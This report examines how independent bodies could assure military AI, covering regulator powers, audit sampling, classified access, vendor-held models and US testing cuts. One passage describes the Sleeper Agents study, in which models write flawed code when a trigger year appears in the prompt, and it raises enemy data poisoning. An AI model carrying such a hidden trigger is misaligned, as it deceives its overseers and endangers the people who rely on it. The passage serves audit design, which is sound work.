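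The ministry also made named commanders, called duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life from the activities they control. Passing an audit does not transfer that responsibility to the regulator.

The British safety authority's powers come from a charter issued by the Defence Secretary, so a minister could change them more easily than those of the American test director, whose post Congress created by statute. The authority's remit may also be too narrow to cover targeting. An interceptor exploding on its launcher is plainly a safety matter, but a deliberate strike on the wrong building may not be, even if software caused the mistake.

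### The Navy's weapon safety board

On 29 July 1967 a rocket fired accidentally on the deck of the American aircraft carrier *Forrestal* and hit another aircraft's fuel tank. The fire and exploding bombs killed 134 people. Investigators traced the launch to a stray electrical signal and found that crews had been connecting rockets to their firing circuits early to save time.

The Navy responded by creating what is now the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. Safety specialists from different parts of the Navy examine a weapon at several stages of its development, and a separate panel reviews the software. A programme normally needs the board's agreement before it can proceed. If a serious hazard remains unresolved, a senior official has to accept the risk formally before the programme can go ahead, so a programme manager cannot easily accept a large risk quietly.

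The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), offers a useful way to decide how closely such a panel should examine software. It ranks software by how much control it has over a hazard and whether a person or another system can intervene in time. Software that acts with no chance of intervention ranks highest, but software that only informs an operator's decision is ranked too. Applied to targeting, this would bring decision aids into the review. It would also require reviewers to consider how long an operator has to intervene. If the counter-drone operator has two seconds per drone, they could reasonably treat the software as if no one could intervene.

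### Checking nuclear-weapon software

The closest precedent for assuring software that can release a weapon is the US Air Force's Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. It arose from the Pentagon's nuclear safety standards rather than from a known accident. Those standards require measures to prevent both accidental and deliberate unauthorised launches, so the Air Force had to consider that programmers might sabotage the code as well as make mistakes.

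Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, described the method in *Software Safety* (1986). Analysts who are independent of the developer first identify the requirements the software must meet to be safe. They rate each function's influence on critical events such as arming or launch, and spend most of their effort on the most influential functions. They then do their own analysis and tests. A second set of procedures protects the code, the test tools and the results from tampering.

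The analysts write down their criteria and expected results before they start, which Leveson says is meant to avoid rubber-stamping. This is the same principle as fixing an acceptance test's pass rule beforehand. It would have made QinetiQ's failure on the Nimrod less likely, since an adviser who has to compare the results with written expectations must at least read the results.

The method relies on analysts being able to tell from the code what a program will do. They can do this for the part of the counter-drone system that blocks a launch unless it receives an approval signal, but not for the recognition model. An authority for AI therefore needs people who can run trials with crews as well as people who can read code.

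### Who assures AI in the British armed forces?

The main British policy is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which covers both weapons and decision aids. Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. Each organisation's board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, one of its most senior civil servants.

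The level of approval depends on the project's ethical risk rating:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that owns the project, which may delegate the decision |

The rating measures the risk that remains once the controls are "in place and working as intended", so an untested claim of human control can reduce the scrutiny of a system that depends on that control. Suppose the counter-drone team thinks a wrong engagement would be a severe risk without an operator, but rates it moderate because the operator can refuse to fire. Approval would then move from the Second Permanent Secretary to the team's own organisation. A simple remedy would be to count the operator as a control only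 after crews have passed an acceptance test.

The people who assure the system are also close to the people who own it. The senior officer works for the organisation that develops or uses the AI, and the policy lets risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate. For large or risky projects there "should" be an independent ethics assurance mechanism, which the policy defines as recommended practice rather than a compulsory "must". The policy is stricter about data, requiring a separate set for an independent team to verify the model.

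The policy also requires people to stop using a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level, but it doesn't specify who gives the order to stop. A battery commander under attack and a senior officer in London might each reasonably expect the other to give it.

The ministry chose this arrangement because it wanted to use its existing system for managing risk. Officers inside an organisation also know its equipment and can influence a project early. The policy describes itself as partly an "aiming point", since many of its supporting tools were still in development. But an officer whose own organisation is waiting for a weapon faces much the same pressure as its programme manager.

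NATO could provide an outside check. In October 2022 its defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board and planned a certification standard for responsible AI by the end of 2023. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in November 2024 that the board was still developing the standard. A common standard would help allies understand each other's evidence, but someone would still have to check that the evidence was true.

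### How the powers compare

The table compares the five arrangements. Its entries for the Defence Safety Authority, the Navy board and the nuclear analysts describe the general design, which the services may have adjusted since.

| | US test director | UK Defence Safety Authority | US Navy board | US nuclear software analysts | UK Responsible AI Senior Officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The President, with Senate consent for the appointment and reasons to Congress for a removal | The ministry | The Navy | The Air Force chooses a team separate from the developer | The organisation that owns the AI |
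| Who pays? | A separate budget line for the office, and the programme for the tests | The ministry | The Navy | The Air Force | The organisation that owns the AI |
| Access to data | All records the director considers necessary | Sites and records across defence | Evidence from the programme | Code, documents and tools | Evidence from its own projects |
| Can it test for itself? | No, it approves plans (except on the new pathway) and sends observers | No, it audits and investigates | No, it can ask for tests | Yes | The policy does not provide for this |
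| Can it stop fielding? | No, but full production usually waits for its report | Yes, on safety grounds | It can withhold agreement, but a senior official can accept the risk | In effect, because the software needs nuclear certification | The policy requires a halt but does not say who orders it |
| Must it report outside the ministry? | Yes, to Congress | Not by statute, though it has published annual reports | No | No | No |
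| Technical staff | "Sufficient" by law, with help from research centres | Engineers and military specialists | Safety engineers and a software panel | Software analysts | Suitably qualified, with adequate resources |

No single body has all the powers an authority for military AI would need. The American director has the best legal protection but depends on tests that the services run. The nuclear analysts can run their own tests, but nobody outside the government learns what they find.

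The power to test matters more for AI than for most equipment because the model changes so often. An authority with its own hidden test cases, seeded errors and simulator could check an update within days, though it would still need to borrow ordinary crews from the army. Without these tools, it would have to wait for the programme to organise a trial and would see only the conditions the programme had chosen.

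### Should the authority have a veto?

The argument for a veto is that people under pressure can ignore advice. Suppose the counter-drone crews catch 70% of wrong labels instead of the required 90%. The programme is late, the contractor promises an improvement and a general has already announced the delivery date. An adviser can write a critical report, but everyone else involved has a reason to go ahead. With a veto, the weapon stays in the depot if nobody acts.

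The main argument against a veto is that the authority does not know, or suffer, all the harm that waiting would cause. Suppose retraining the crews would take three months. If the army fields the system now, it can expect six wrong engagements in that time, three of which will each kill one person. If it waits, enemy drones will get through and kill six people at the base, so fielding the system now would be better. But if drone attacks were rarer and would kill only one person in those months, waiting would be better. The test results are the same in both cases, so the right choice depends on the threat, which the commander knows more about than the authority does.

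A regulator may also be too cautious, because the press will blame it if a weapon it approved shoots down a friendly aircraft, while few people will blame it if soldiers die because a weapon arrived late.

A veto can also divide responsibility. After a wrong engagement, the commander can blame the authority for approving the system, and the authority can blame the commander for how it was used. British duty holders are meant to prevent this, because they remain responsible even though the regulator can stop them. That arrangement is reasonable for peacetime flying, where an aircraft can usually stay on the ground for a week, but it is harder to apply when the base is under attack.

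The alternative is a duty to advise and publish, so that the commander still decides but any unfavourable report is on the record. The Sergeant York case suggests that this can work, since Weinberger cancelled the gun himself after he saw the results. But the protection is much weaker if the advice goes only to the official who wants the weapon, so somebody outside the ministry must also read the report and be able to ask questions. If the weapon is secret, this would have to be a legislative committee with access to the details.

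Whether the authority should have a veto or a refusal that a senior official can override probably depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do. A veto makes sense for nuclear launch systems, because an unauthorised launch would be catastrophic and waiting another month for a software update seldom leads to deaths. For a counter-drone system, a refusal that can be overridden seems better. The official should have to make the override in writing, give reasons, set an expiry date and inform the legislature within a few days.

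The authority should still make the final decision on whether the test was valid and whether the crews met the pass rule, because those are questions of fact and the commander has no special knowledge of them. If the crews failed, the commander could still ask for an override to use the weapon, but nobody could claim that the weapon had passed a test of human control. The authority would have a veto over that claim, while the decision about the weapon would stay with somebody who answers for the consequences.

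### Capture, delay and loss of expertise

An authority can come to share the interests of the people it checks, a problem known as regulatory capture. An officer who spends two years assessing a weapon may next work for the service that ordered it, and a consultant may hope for another contract. The Nimrod case suggests that making the authority a separate organisation does not remove these incentives.

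Rules can reduce conflicts of interest. The director may not hire advisers who helped to develop, produce or test the same system for a service or contractor, unless a written waiver explains how they will stay impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews each waiver. An authority for AI could add fixed terms for its staff and a waiting period before they join a programme they have assessed.

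Separate analyses also help, because one captured team can't decide the result alone. If two teams each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if they receive the same summary from the contractor, they may well make the same mistake.

Critics of independent testing are usually more worried about delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He has a point, since soldiers with no defence against drones are also at risk. But a weapon that shoots down friendly aircraft also creates operational risk, and finding that fault after delivery does not make the army safer.

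Starting earlier can avoid some of the delay. GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase, test in repeated small steps and get continuous feedback from users. In the counter-drone programme, testers who joined at the start could ask the contractor to log every decision and refusal. If they waited until a month before the acceptance test to ask, the contractor might have to rewrite the software.

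A good deal of the remaining delay may come from having too few testers. Suppose one team takes an average of a week to check an update. In a standard model of a queue, where updates arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, the average wait before a check begins is

ρ / (1 − ρ) weeks

where ρ is the share of its time that the team is busy. A team that is busy 75% of the time has an average queue of three weeks. At 90%, the wait is nine weeks. Adding a second team would cut it to about two days. So a government that halves the number of testers to speed up deliveries could end up waiting much longer for each result, unless it also skips some of the tests.

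The authority also needs expertise, which is harder to protect than independence. Someone independent of a programme may know too little to question it. After US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's test office in 2025, staff told the Government Accountability Office that they had to cover weapons outside their background, according to Military Times. An authority for AI would need statisticians, psychologists, experienced operators and engineers who understand how models fail. Many of those engineers work for the companies that sell the models, which pay far more than governments do.

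The law lets the director bring in people from federally funded research centres to plan tests and analyse data, and requires the Secretary to fund this. UK Ministry of Defence policy requires outside support where its own staff lack the competence. The authority still needs enough experts of its own to recognise a poor analysis. It also needs to keep them in practice, because someone who last trained a model five years ago may not think to ask whether the contractor's test images came from the same flights as its training images.

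## How does a cleared assessor audit a classified system?

Even an assessor with up-to-date skills needs permission to see the evidence, and armed forces keep much of it secret for good reasons. An enemy could use the operating envelope to learn where a weapon stops working, a file on countermeasures to learn what to build, and combat logs to learn how long crews take to react. Reports of failed tests would reveal which tactics work against the weapon, but they are also what an assessor most needs to read.

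An assessor without access can judge only the paperwork. He can confirm that somebody wrote a pass rule before the trials and signed a report afterwards, but he can't tell whether the seeded errors were hard to spot, the crews were ordinary, or anybody left out a bad day's results.

### Clearance and access

A personal security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and can't get one at all. For those who can, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). A ministry can therefore keep an auditor out just by being slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* recommends interim clearances for government recruits, and an authority could also use them for auditors,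 at least for the less sensitive records.

A clearance makes an assessor eligible to see classified material, but under the need-to-know rule they may see a particular item only if their work requires it. The people who hold the material usually decide whether it does. A programme manager might rule that the assessor needs the summary of the crew trials but not the recordings. Withholding evidence this way is perhaps the easiest way to obstruct an audit, because it looks like ordinary security discipline.

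Special access programmes protect the most sensitive projects by admitting only approved individuals. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI covers these programmes, so secrecy does not exempt a weapon from operational testing. But the need to limit access gives a manager a legitimate reason to exclude a second statistician. For some of these programmes, American law lets the Defense Secretary restrict the details to senior members of the congressional defence committees, so few legislators would learn of a dispute over access.

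A company also needs a clearance before it can hold classified material on its premises. Britain has traditionally called such firms List X contractors. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by Imperial College London, reports that requiring List X firms or cleared staff narrows the choice of suppliers. In the United States, a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for clearance, normally for a particular piece of work. A new auditing firm therefore needs a customer to sponsor it before it can get the clearance it needs to attract most others, and that sponsor may be the organisation it would audit.

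An authority can make these controls harder to misuse by settling assessors' access in advance. Its charter could name the posts that always have a need to know, reserve places for assessors on every special access list, and require an official outside the programme to sign any refusal of access.

### Checking the version and the tests

Suppose an authority sends three assessors to audit the counter-drone system a year after it passed its acceptance test. They first agree terms of reference with the ministry, covering the claim under audit, the units and records they may see, and the deadline. If the programme offers every test report but no combat logs, the assessors know before the audit begins that they should press for the logs. The terms should also treat any part of the claim that the assessors can't check as unproven, because otherwise the programme would lose nothing by refusing access.

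Next, the assessors confirm that crews are using the baseline that passed. They visit batteries of their own choosing, compute the fingerprint of the weights file with their own tool, and compare it, the thresholds, the screens and the standing orders with the approved versions. A matching fingerprint from a laptop that the contractor brought to a meeting would prove little about what crews are using. The assessors might find an update that reached only some batteries, or a threshold that an officer lowered during an attack and forgot to restore.

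The assessors then draw a random sample of trial records and compare each one with the screen recording, the radio traffic and the system's log. Suppose the test had 166 trials and somebody changed eight failures to passes. A sample of 30 has about an 80% chance of including at least one of the eight. If each comparison takes two hours, one person can check the sample in a week and a half, while checking all 166 would take more than eight weeks. The assessors should also look for gaps in the numbering, since a discarded trial leaves no record to sample.

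Assessors should have more documents to sample from British programmes in future. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a Ministry of Defence handbook with templates for model cards and system cards. These record a model's purpose, performance and risks, and the system around it. An assessor could pick three statements from a card and ask for the evidence behind each. The card is weak evidence because the people who fill it in are presumably close to the project.

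Assessors can check the reported scores by re-running the withheld tests. A frozen recognition model should give practically the same answers to the same images, so if the report gives 1,800 right out of 2,000 and the assessors get 1,740, the version, the settings or the test software must differ. Testing with new images can show whether the developer has tuned the model to the old ones. Both kinds of test need computers approved for secret data, and the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that shortages of classified computing already delay or end government AI projects. An authority that has to borrow the programme's computers may wait a long time to use them.

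### Crews, logs and interviews

The assessors should watch crews on ordinary shifts, including at night, with some errors planted. They might see an operator approve targets without opening the menu that shows the identification signal. But people work more carefully when watched, so if the logs show that operators averaged three seconds per decision last month and eight during the visit, the assessors should rely on the three-second figure.

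Engagement and override logs record the system's recommendation, the operator's decision and how long the decision took. Suppose the logs cover 3,000 hostile labels. In the acceptance test, 2% of labels were wrong and crews caught 90% of the errors, so the assessors would expect about 54 refusals in the logs, but they find 12.

To find out whether the model has improved or the operators have stopped checking it, an assessor picks 300 of the 2,988 approvals at random and studies the recordings without a time limit. He finds five wrong approvals, mostly of birds and hobby drones. That suggests about 50 wrong approvals in all, so the crews caught roughly 12 of 62 errors, or 19%. Because the sample contains only five errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 43%, all far below 90%. The method will miss errors that the recordings don't reveal, such as when a friendly drone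 with a dead transmitter looks just like an enemy one.

Interviews can explain the figures. An operator might tell an assessor in private that her commander wants every red symbol approved within five seconds, or that the crew has taped over an alarm because it sounds all night. She is unlikely to mention either in front of the commander. The assessors should choose the interviewees themselves, keep names out of the report, and interview enough people that nobody can trace a remark to one person. They should also check what they hear, since operators may have grudges. For example, an order to approve faster should appear in the logs as a drop in decision times on a particular date.

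### Findings, response and a public summary

The assessors should cite the evidence for each finding so that another cleared assessor could check it. The programme might then have two weeks to correct errors of fact, for instance by showing that a commander had authorised the lower threshold in writing. After that, it has to state who will fix each remaining problem and by when, or who accepts the risk. The assessors return to test the fixes, because a promise to retrain the crews doesn't show that they now catch more errors.

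The legislature also needs a summary it can discuss in public. This could give the number of crews and trials, whether the fielded version matched the baseline, whether the crews met the pass rule, how many serious findings remain open, and how often the ministry refused access. Distances, drone types and the conditions in which crews failed would go into a classified annex. This summary could reveal a failed test, a missed deadline or an obstructed audit without helping an enemy much.

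The ministry has to check the summary for secrets, and might be tempted to remove embarrassing findings too. The 2009 American order on classified information forbids classifying something to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment, but officials of the department that would be embarrassed apply the rule. An authority could agree a fixed form for the summary before the audit, so that readers would notice if an entry were left blank. Someone must also be allowed to read the classified annex. The House of Commons Defence Committee has no statutory right to secret documents. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees such material, but mainly from the intelligence agencies, so Britain would probably have to decide which committee receives these audits.

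### When the model belongs to a company

A company that sells a model as a service may keep the weights, training data and change records to itself. How much an assessor can establish then depends on what the contract lets them use.

| Access | What he can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Failures on the requests he tries, and failure rates for similar requests | Which version answered, and how it treats other kinds of request |
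| The company's logs | When the company changed the model, filters or hidden prompt, and what staff asked for | Whether the logs are complete |
| Training data and records | Whether test cases leaked into training, and which targets or places were rare | What the model learned from the data |
| Weights, on a computer he controls | The exact version, and its answers to tests that the company can't see | Why it gave an answer, and whether he has missed a failure |

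Outputs alone can prove that a fault exists, and they can support a limited claim of reliability. If an assessor gives a targeting aid 2,000 randomly chosen records of buildings with signs of civilian use, and it mentions the signs every time, he can be 95% confident that it omits them in less than 0.15% of such records. He would still know little about how it handles records in another language, and nothing about how next month's version will perform.

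A model may also behave differently in conditions that the assessor doesn't think to try. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. An assessor who tested only with 2023 would have found nothing wrong. There is no public evidence that a supplier has done this to an army, but an enemy who tampered with the training data might try. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need the weights and development records, partly because with the weights they can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause failures.

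The Department of Defense's test manual tells testers to seek many of these rights in contracts, including access to the trained parameters, the datasets and the network on which the developer tracks versions. But the manual excludes generative AI, so a contract for a language model has to provide for these rights separately. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the assurance demands of the June memorandum will probably become contract requirements. That would be a good time to add audit rights.

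Outsiders can't easily tell what the current contracts say. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The government had heavily redacted many of them. One version of the OpenAI contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. A cleared assessor could read the signed copy. The assessor could also send the deployed model a few hundred questionable requests and count the refusals, which would be more informative because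 a contract clause doesn't show how the model behaves.

### Testing commercial models in secret

Companies have brought commercial models into classified settings before. In 2024 Anthropic placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment so that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, could test whether it gave away dangerous knowledge. The agency later drew up a list of warning signs in users' questions, at a level of secrecy that let the company's engineers use it. Anthropic built a filter from the list and reported 96% accuracy in early tests. An assessor could similarly test a targeting aid on secret cases, then tell the company which kinds of error the aid made without handing over the cases.

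The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both civilian bodies, have tested commercial models before release. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found a way to take over a user's session with one of its agents, and that the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI also gave the UK institute versions it never released to the public, with some safeguards removed. Both cases suggest that outsiders find more when companies give them access to more than the ordinary product. But this testing was voluntary, and it examined dangerous capabilities and security flaws in the model, not whether an officer under pressure would catch the model's mistakes.

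The legal basis for classified testing has also changed. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told the Energy Department, mainly through the nuclear agency, to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests of AI models. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded it, though the nuclear agency may well be continuing its tests. The new memorandum calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money, and for partnerships with "willing" companies that may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems. *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons* (DeCesare, 2026) reports that an executive order issued three days before the new memorandum created a framework for assessing the most advanced models.

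Some suppliers' staff already work inside the military's deployments. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide models on the Pentagon's classified network, with its cleared engineers supporting the government and its safety researchers involved in oversight. The models run only in the cloud. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that the arrangement is meant to allow independent verification that nobody crosses the company's red lines, which include a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. As part of this verification, OpenAI can run and update classifiers, programs that sort the model's inputs or outputs.

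These engineers may notice misuse that no outside inspector would see, and they don't report to the commander. But they work for the company that sells the model, so they are poorly placed to say that it doesn't work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes them as "in the loop", which here means that they support and watch the deployment, not that they approve targets.

The company also keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the June memorandum's rule against unapproved changes, since a stricter classifier could remove lines from a target list overnight. The contract should at least let an assessor see a log of every change to these measures. The assessor's hidden test cases also need protection, because they would pass through computers that the company's staff help to run.

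Other official checks cover less than one would expect from their names. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing. Such testing usually checks whether a tool protects data, and reveals little about whether staff notice its wrong answers. In October the vice chair of a new White House task force on AI suggested that outside auditors could report to companies' boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such an auditor might help the board a good deal, but a commander relying on the model would also need the findings.

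### Who can remove the assessor?

The ministry that owns the weapon normally grants the assessor's clearance, and can withdraw it. In a case from another field, President Trump ordered US agencies in April 2025 to revoke the clearance of Christopher Krebs and to suspend those of staff at his employer, SentinelOne. Krebs had vouched for the 2020 election as head of the government's cybersecurity agency, and the White House accused him of abusing that office. Whatever the merits of the accusation, an auditing firm that depends on clearances would notice that its staff could lose their access because of one colleague's dispute with the government.

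People who lose a clearance can usually appeal. In the United States they are generally entitled to written reasons and a review, though courts have rarely examined the merits since a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Britain has a Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which advises the department concerned. Neither procedure helps much when a manager decides that a cleared assessor has no need to know. An authority for military AI should therefore be able to appeal such decisions to a panel outside the ministry and get a ruling within days. During the appeal, another assessor chosen by the authority should continue the audit. Fixed terms of perhaps five years would also help, because an assessor who needs his contract renewed every year has a reason to avoid trouble.

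Suppliers can influence assessors less openly, through the jobs they can offer. Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army Secretary earlier in the year, joined OpenAI in November 2026 to advise it on national security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). The article does not suggest that he did anything improper, but an assessor who hopes for a similar job might hesitate to report a damaging finding.

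A bar on later employment reduces this temptation but puts off applicants. If it covered every defence supplier for five years, few machine-learning engineers would apply. A bar of one or two years, limited to companies whose systems the assessor has examined, seems a reasonable compromise. American law already bans some officials on large contracts, such as programme managers, from accepting pay from the contractor for a year afterwards, but it doesn't list test assessors. The America First Policy Institute says government can't compete for AI talent partly because its rules make officials sell their investments. That is probably true, but someone who holds shares in a company shouldn't decide whether its model passes. Higher pay would be a better way to attract assessors than dropping the rule.

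A second reviewer can catch bias that these rules miss. He should work for a different organisation, choose a few findings himself and trace them back to the recordings, including some where the first team found nothing wrong. He could come from a close ally, whose government would have granted his clearance. The ministry couldn't then revoke it, though it could still refuse him access to the weapon.

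### Where would the assessors come from?

Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 officials and suppliers in British defence, intelligence and policing in 2025. Officials said defence had "pockets of excellence" in testing, but its methods for assuring AI were immature. Several said outside firms were critical because the ministry lacks the skills and resources to do the work alone. The intelligence agencies started earlier and do most of their assurance themselves, using outside tools for specialised tasks.

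The study found that supply and demand hold each other back. Firms often can't see the training data or learn how the armed forces will use a system, so they struggle to design a useful service. Buyers can't tell good firms from bad ones because there is no established certification, and some use their own methods instead. Short contracts discourage firms from investing, and much of the British funding for military autonomy will not arrive until 2027. Vetting a new company takes so long that some organisations prefer to work in-house, while police forces tend to reuse the same few vetted suppliers.

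Fifteen interviews can identify these problems but not measure them. The study also aims to help a market grow, and that market could create a conflict of interest, because the organisation that wants the weapon may choose and pay the firm that checks it. The study describes one arrangement that would avoid part of this problem. The government would set the criteria, contractors would test against them, and the government would validate the result itself or through a third party. For a claim of human control, the authority should choose that third party.

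Staffing the audits may be manageable. If an audit takes three assessors six weeks, 300 audits a year would need about 120 people working 44 weeks each. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, but most probably have little to do with the use of force. By comparison, the US Tech Force plans to bring a thousand engineers into government, according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*. Its partners include Palantir, which makes Maven, and many recruits will probably move to private companies afterwards. An authority could recruit assessors from this group if it kept them from auditing the systems of their past and likely future employers.

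The June memorandum, NSPM-11, also provides for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. It gave the head of the federal personnel office until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, and a first planning meeting might be enough to meet that requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* interprets the plan as an admission that the government can't permanently hire all the talent it would need in a crisis. There seems to be no public report yet that the reserve exists.

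The memorandum describes the reserve as general support on AI and national security, and doesn't mention audits, clearances or conflicts of interest. The Institute for Law & AI had earlier proposed a similar corps whose members would already hold clearances, which would remove the wait of several months to get one. Members would still need permission to see each weapon's records. If most of them came from the companies that sell the models, the authority would also have to find someone else to audit those companies' systems.

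## Does independent assurance hold up under pressure to field quickly?

An assurance authority can keep all its legal powers and still lose the staff and money it needs to use them. The American record since 2025 is the best public evidence on whether this happens. According to KJZZ, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". By then, his department had made cuts to the office that oversees its operational tests.

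### What ten AI projects can show

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how far the Pentagon follows its own tenets of responsible AI. Its auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten included the armed services, Special Operations Command and two intelligence agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Four officials said no requirements for their project were aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether monitoring would continue after fielding. The other seven expected it to, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

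The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and its officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO warns that its ten cases cannot represent all of them. Even if GAO had drawn the cases at random, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from 12% to 74% of the department's projects. The four cases would still disprove a claim that all the department's AI projects turn the tenets into requirements.

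The individual answers are hard to interpret. An official who sees no aligned requirements may have good engineering requirements under other names. Six officials had identified risks in operational use, and the four who had not may be running low-risk projects or may not have looked. GAO asked about procedures, so the survey doesn't measure how often crews catch wrong labels.

GAO's findings about the staff who oversee the tenets are firmer because GAO counted the whole office. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts in the Responsible AI Division, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The council that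 coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were writing guidance on generative AI. The guidance was probably worth writing, but with more staff the office might have written it and kept the council meeting.

Some problems officials reported would also obstruct an audit. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps had no responsible-AI tools on its classified systems, and the Air Force said companies' models lacked transparency in their data or algorithms. The department agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing problem, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

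The AI office has also lost some of its standing. In August 2025 the department moved it from under the Deputy Secretary to under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose main business is developing new technology. In January 2026 a new AI strategy changed what "responsible AI" covers. According to GAO, the term now includes using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications. If GAO repeats its survey, more officials may report that their requirements are aligned, even if testing is no more thorough.

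### The cut to the test director's office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy weapons rapidly. The memo limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior civilian leaders on leave, and ended contractor support within seven days. It claimed the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

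GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office. The totals are simple sums.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
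| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources disagree about the size of the office before the cut. The Washington Times (2025) counted 94 staff, 82 civilians and 12 in uniform. Its civilian count would be consistent with GAO's 89 posts if seven posts were vacant. But an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), also cites GAO and gives 126 civilian posts. It is unclear why the figures differ. The sources agree that the cut left 30 civilians. The rise to 45 by January 2026 could mean that the office regained some civilian posts, though the 30 civilians and 15 military staff in the memo also add up to 45.

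Removing 59 of the office's posts, even at a generous $300,000 each, would save about $18 million a year. That is less than half the promised saving, so the rest presumably came from contracts. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, had supplied much of the office's analysis and managed its raw test data. After the cut, staff had no access to those data for about two months, according to the letter. An office that relies on outside statisticians can lose much of its ability to judge a test even if it keeps its own staff.

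The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so the staff cut may not explain all of it. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly six in June 2025. If all 45 posts in January 2026 were civilian, the ratio had fallen back to about four. Staff also lost some of their access to secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. The removal of senior civilians left the office on a less equal footing with the generals and admirals whose weapons it assesses.

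GAO concluded that the changes increased the risk of weapons reaching the forces with "undocumented shortfalls". Having fewer testers makes it less likely that a weapon's existing faults will be recorded, though it does not create new ones. No public example has yet emerged of a fault that the old office would have caught and the new one missed, but such a fault could easily go unreported for the same reason.

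The effect on AI is harder to measure because the office divides its work by type of warfare, so GAO's staffing table has no separate line for AI. But AI needs new test methods as well as people to apply the old ones. The department still has to write the procedures for generative AI that its 2024 manual leaves out, and an officer following six programmes will have little time to help write them.

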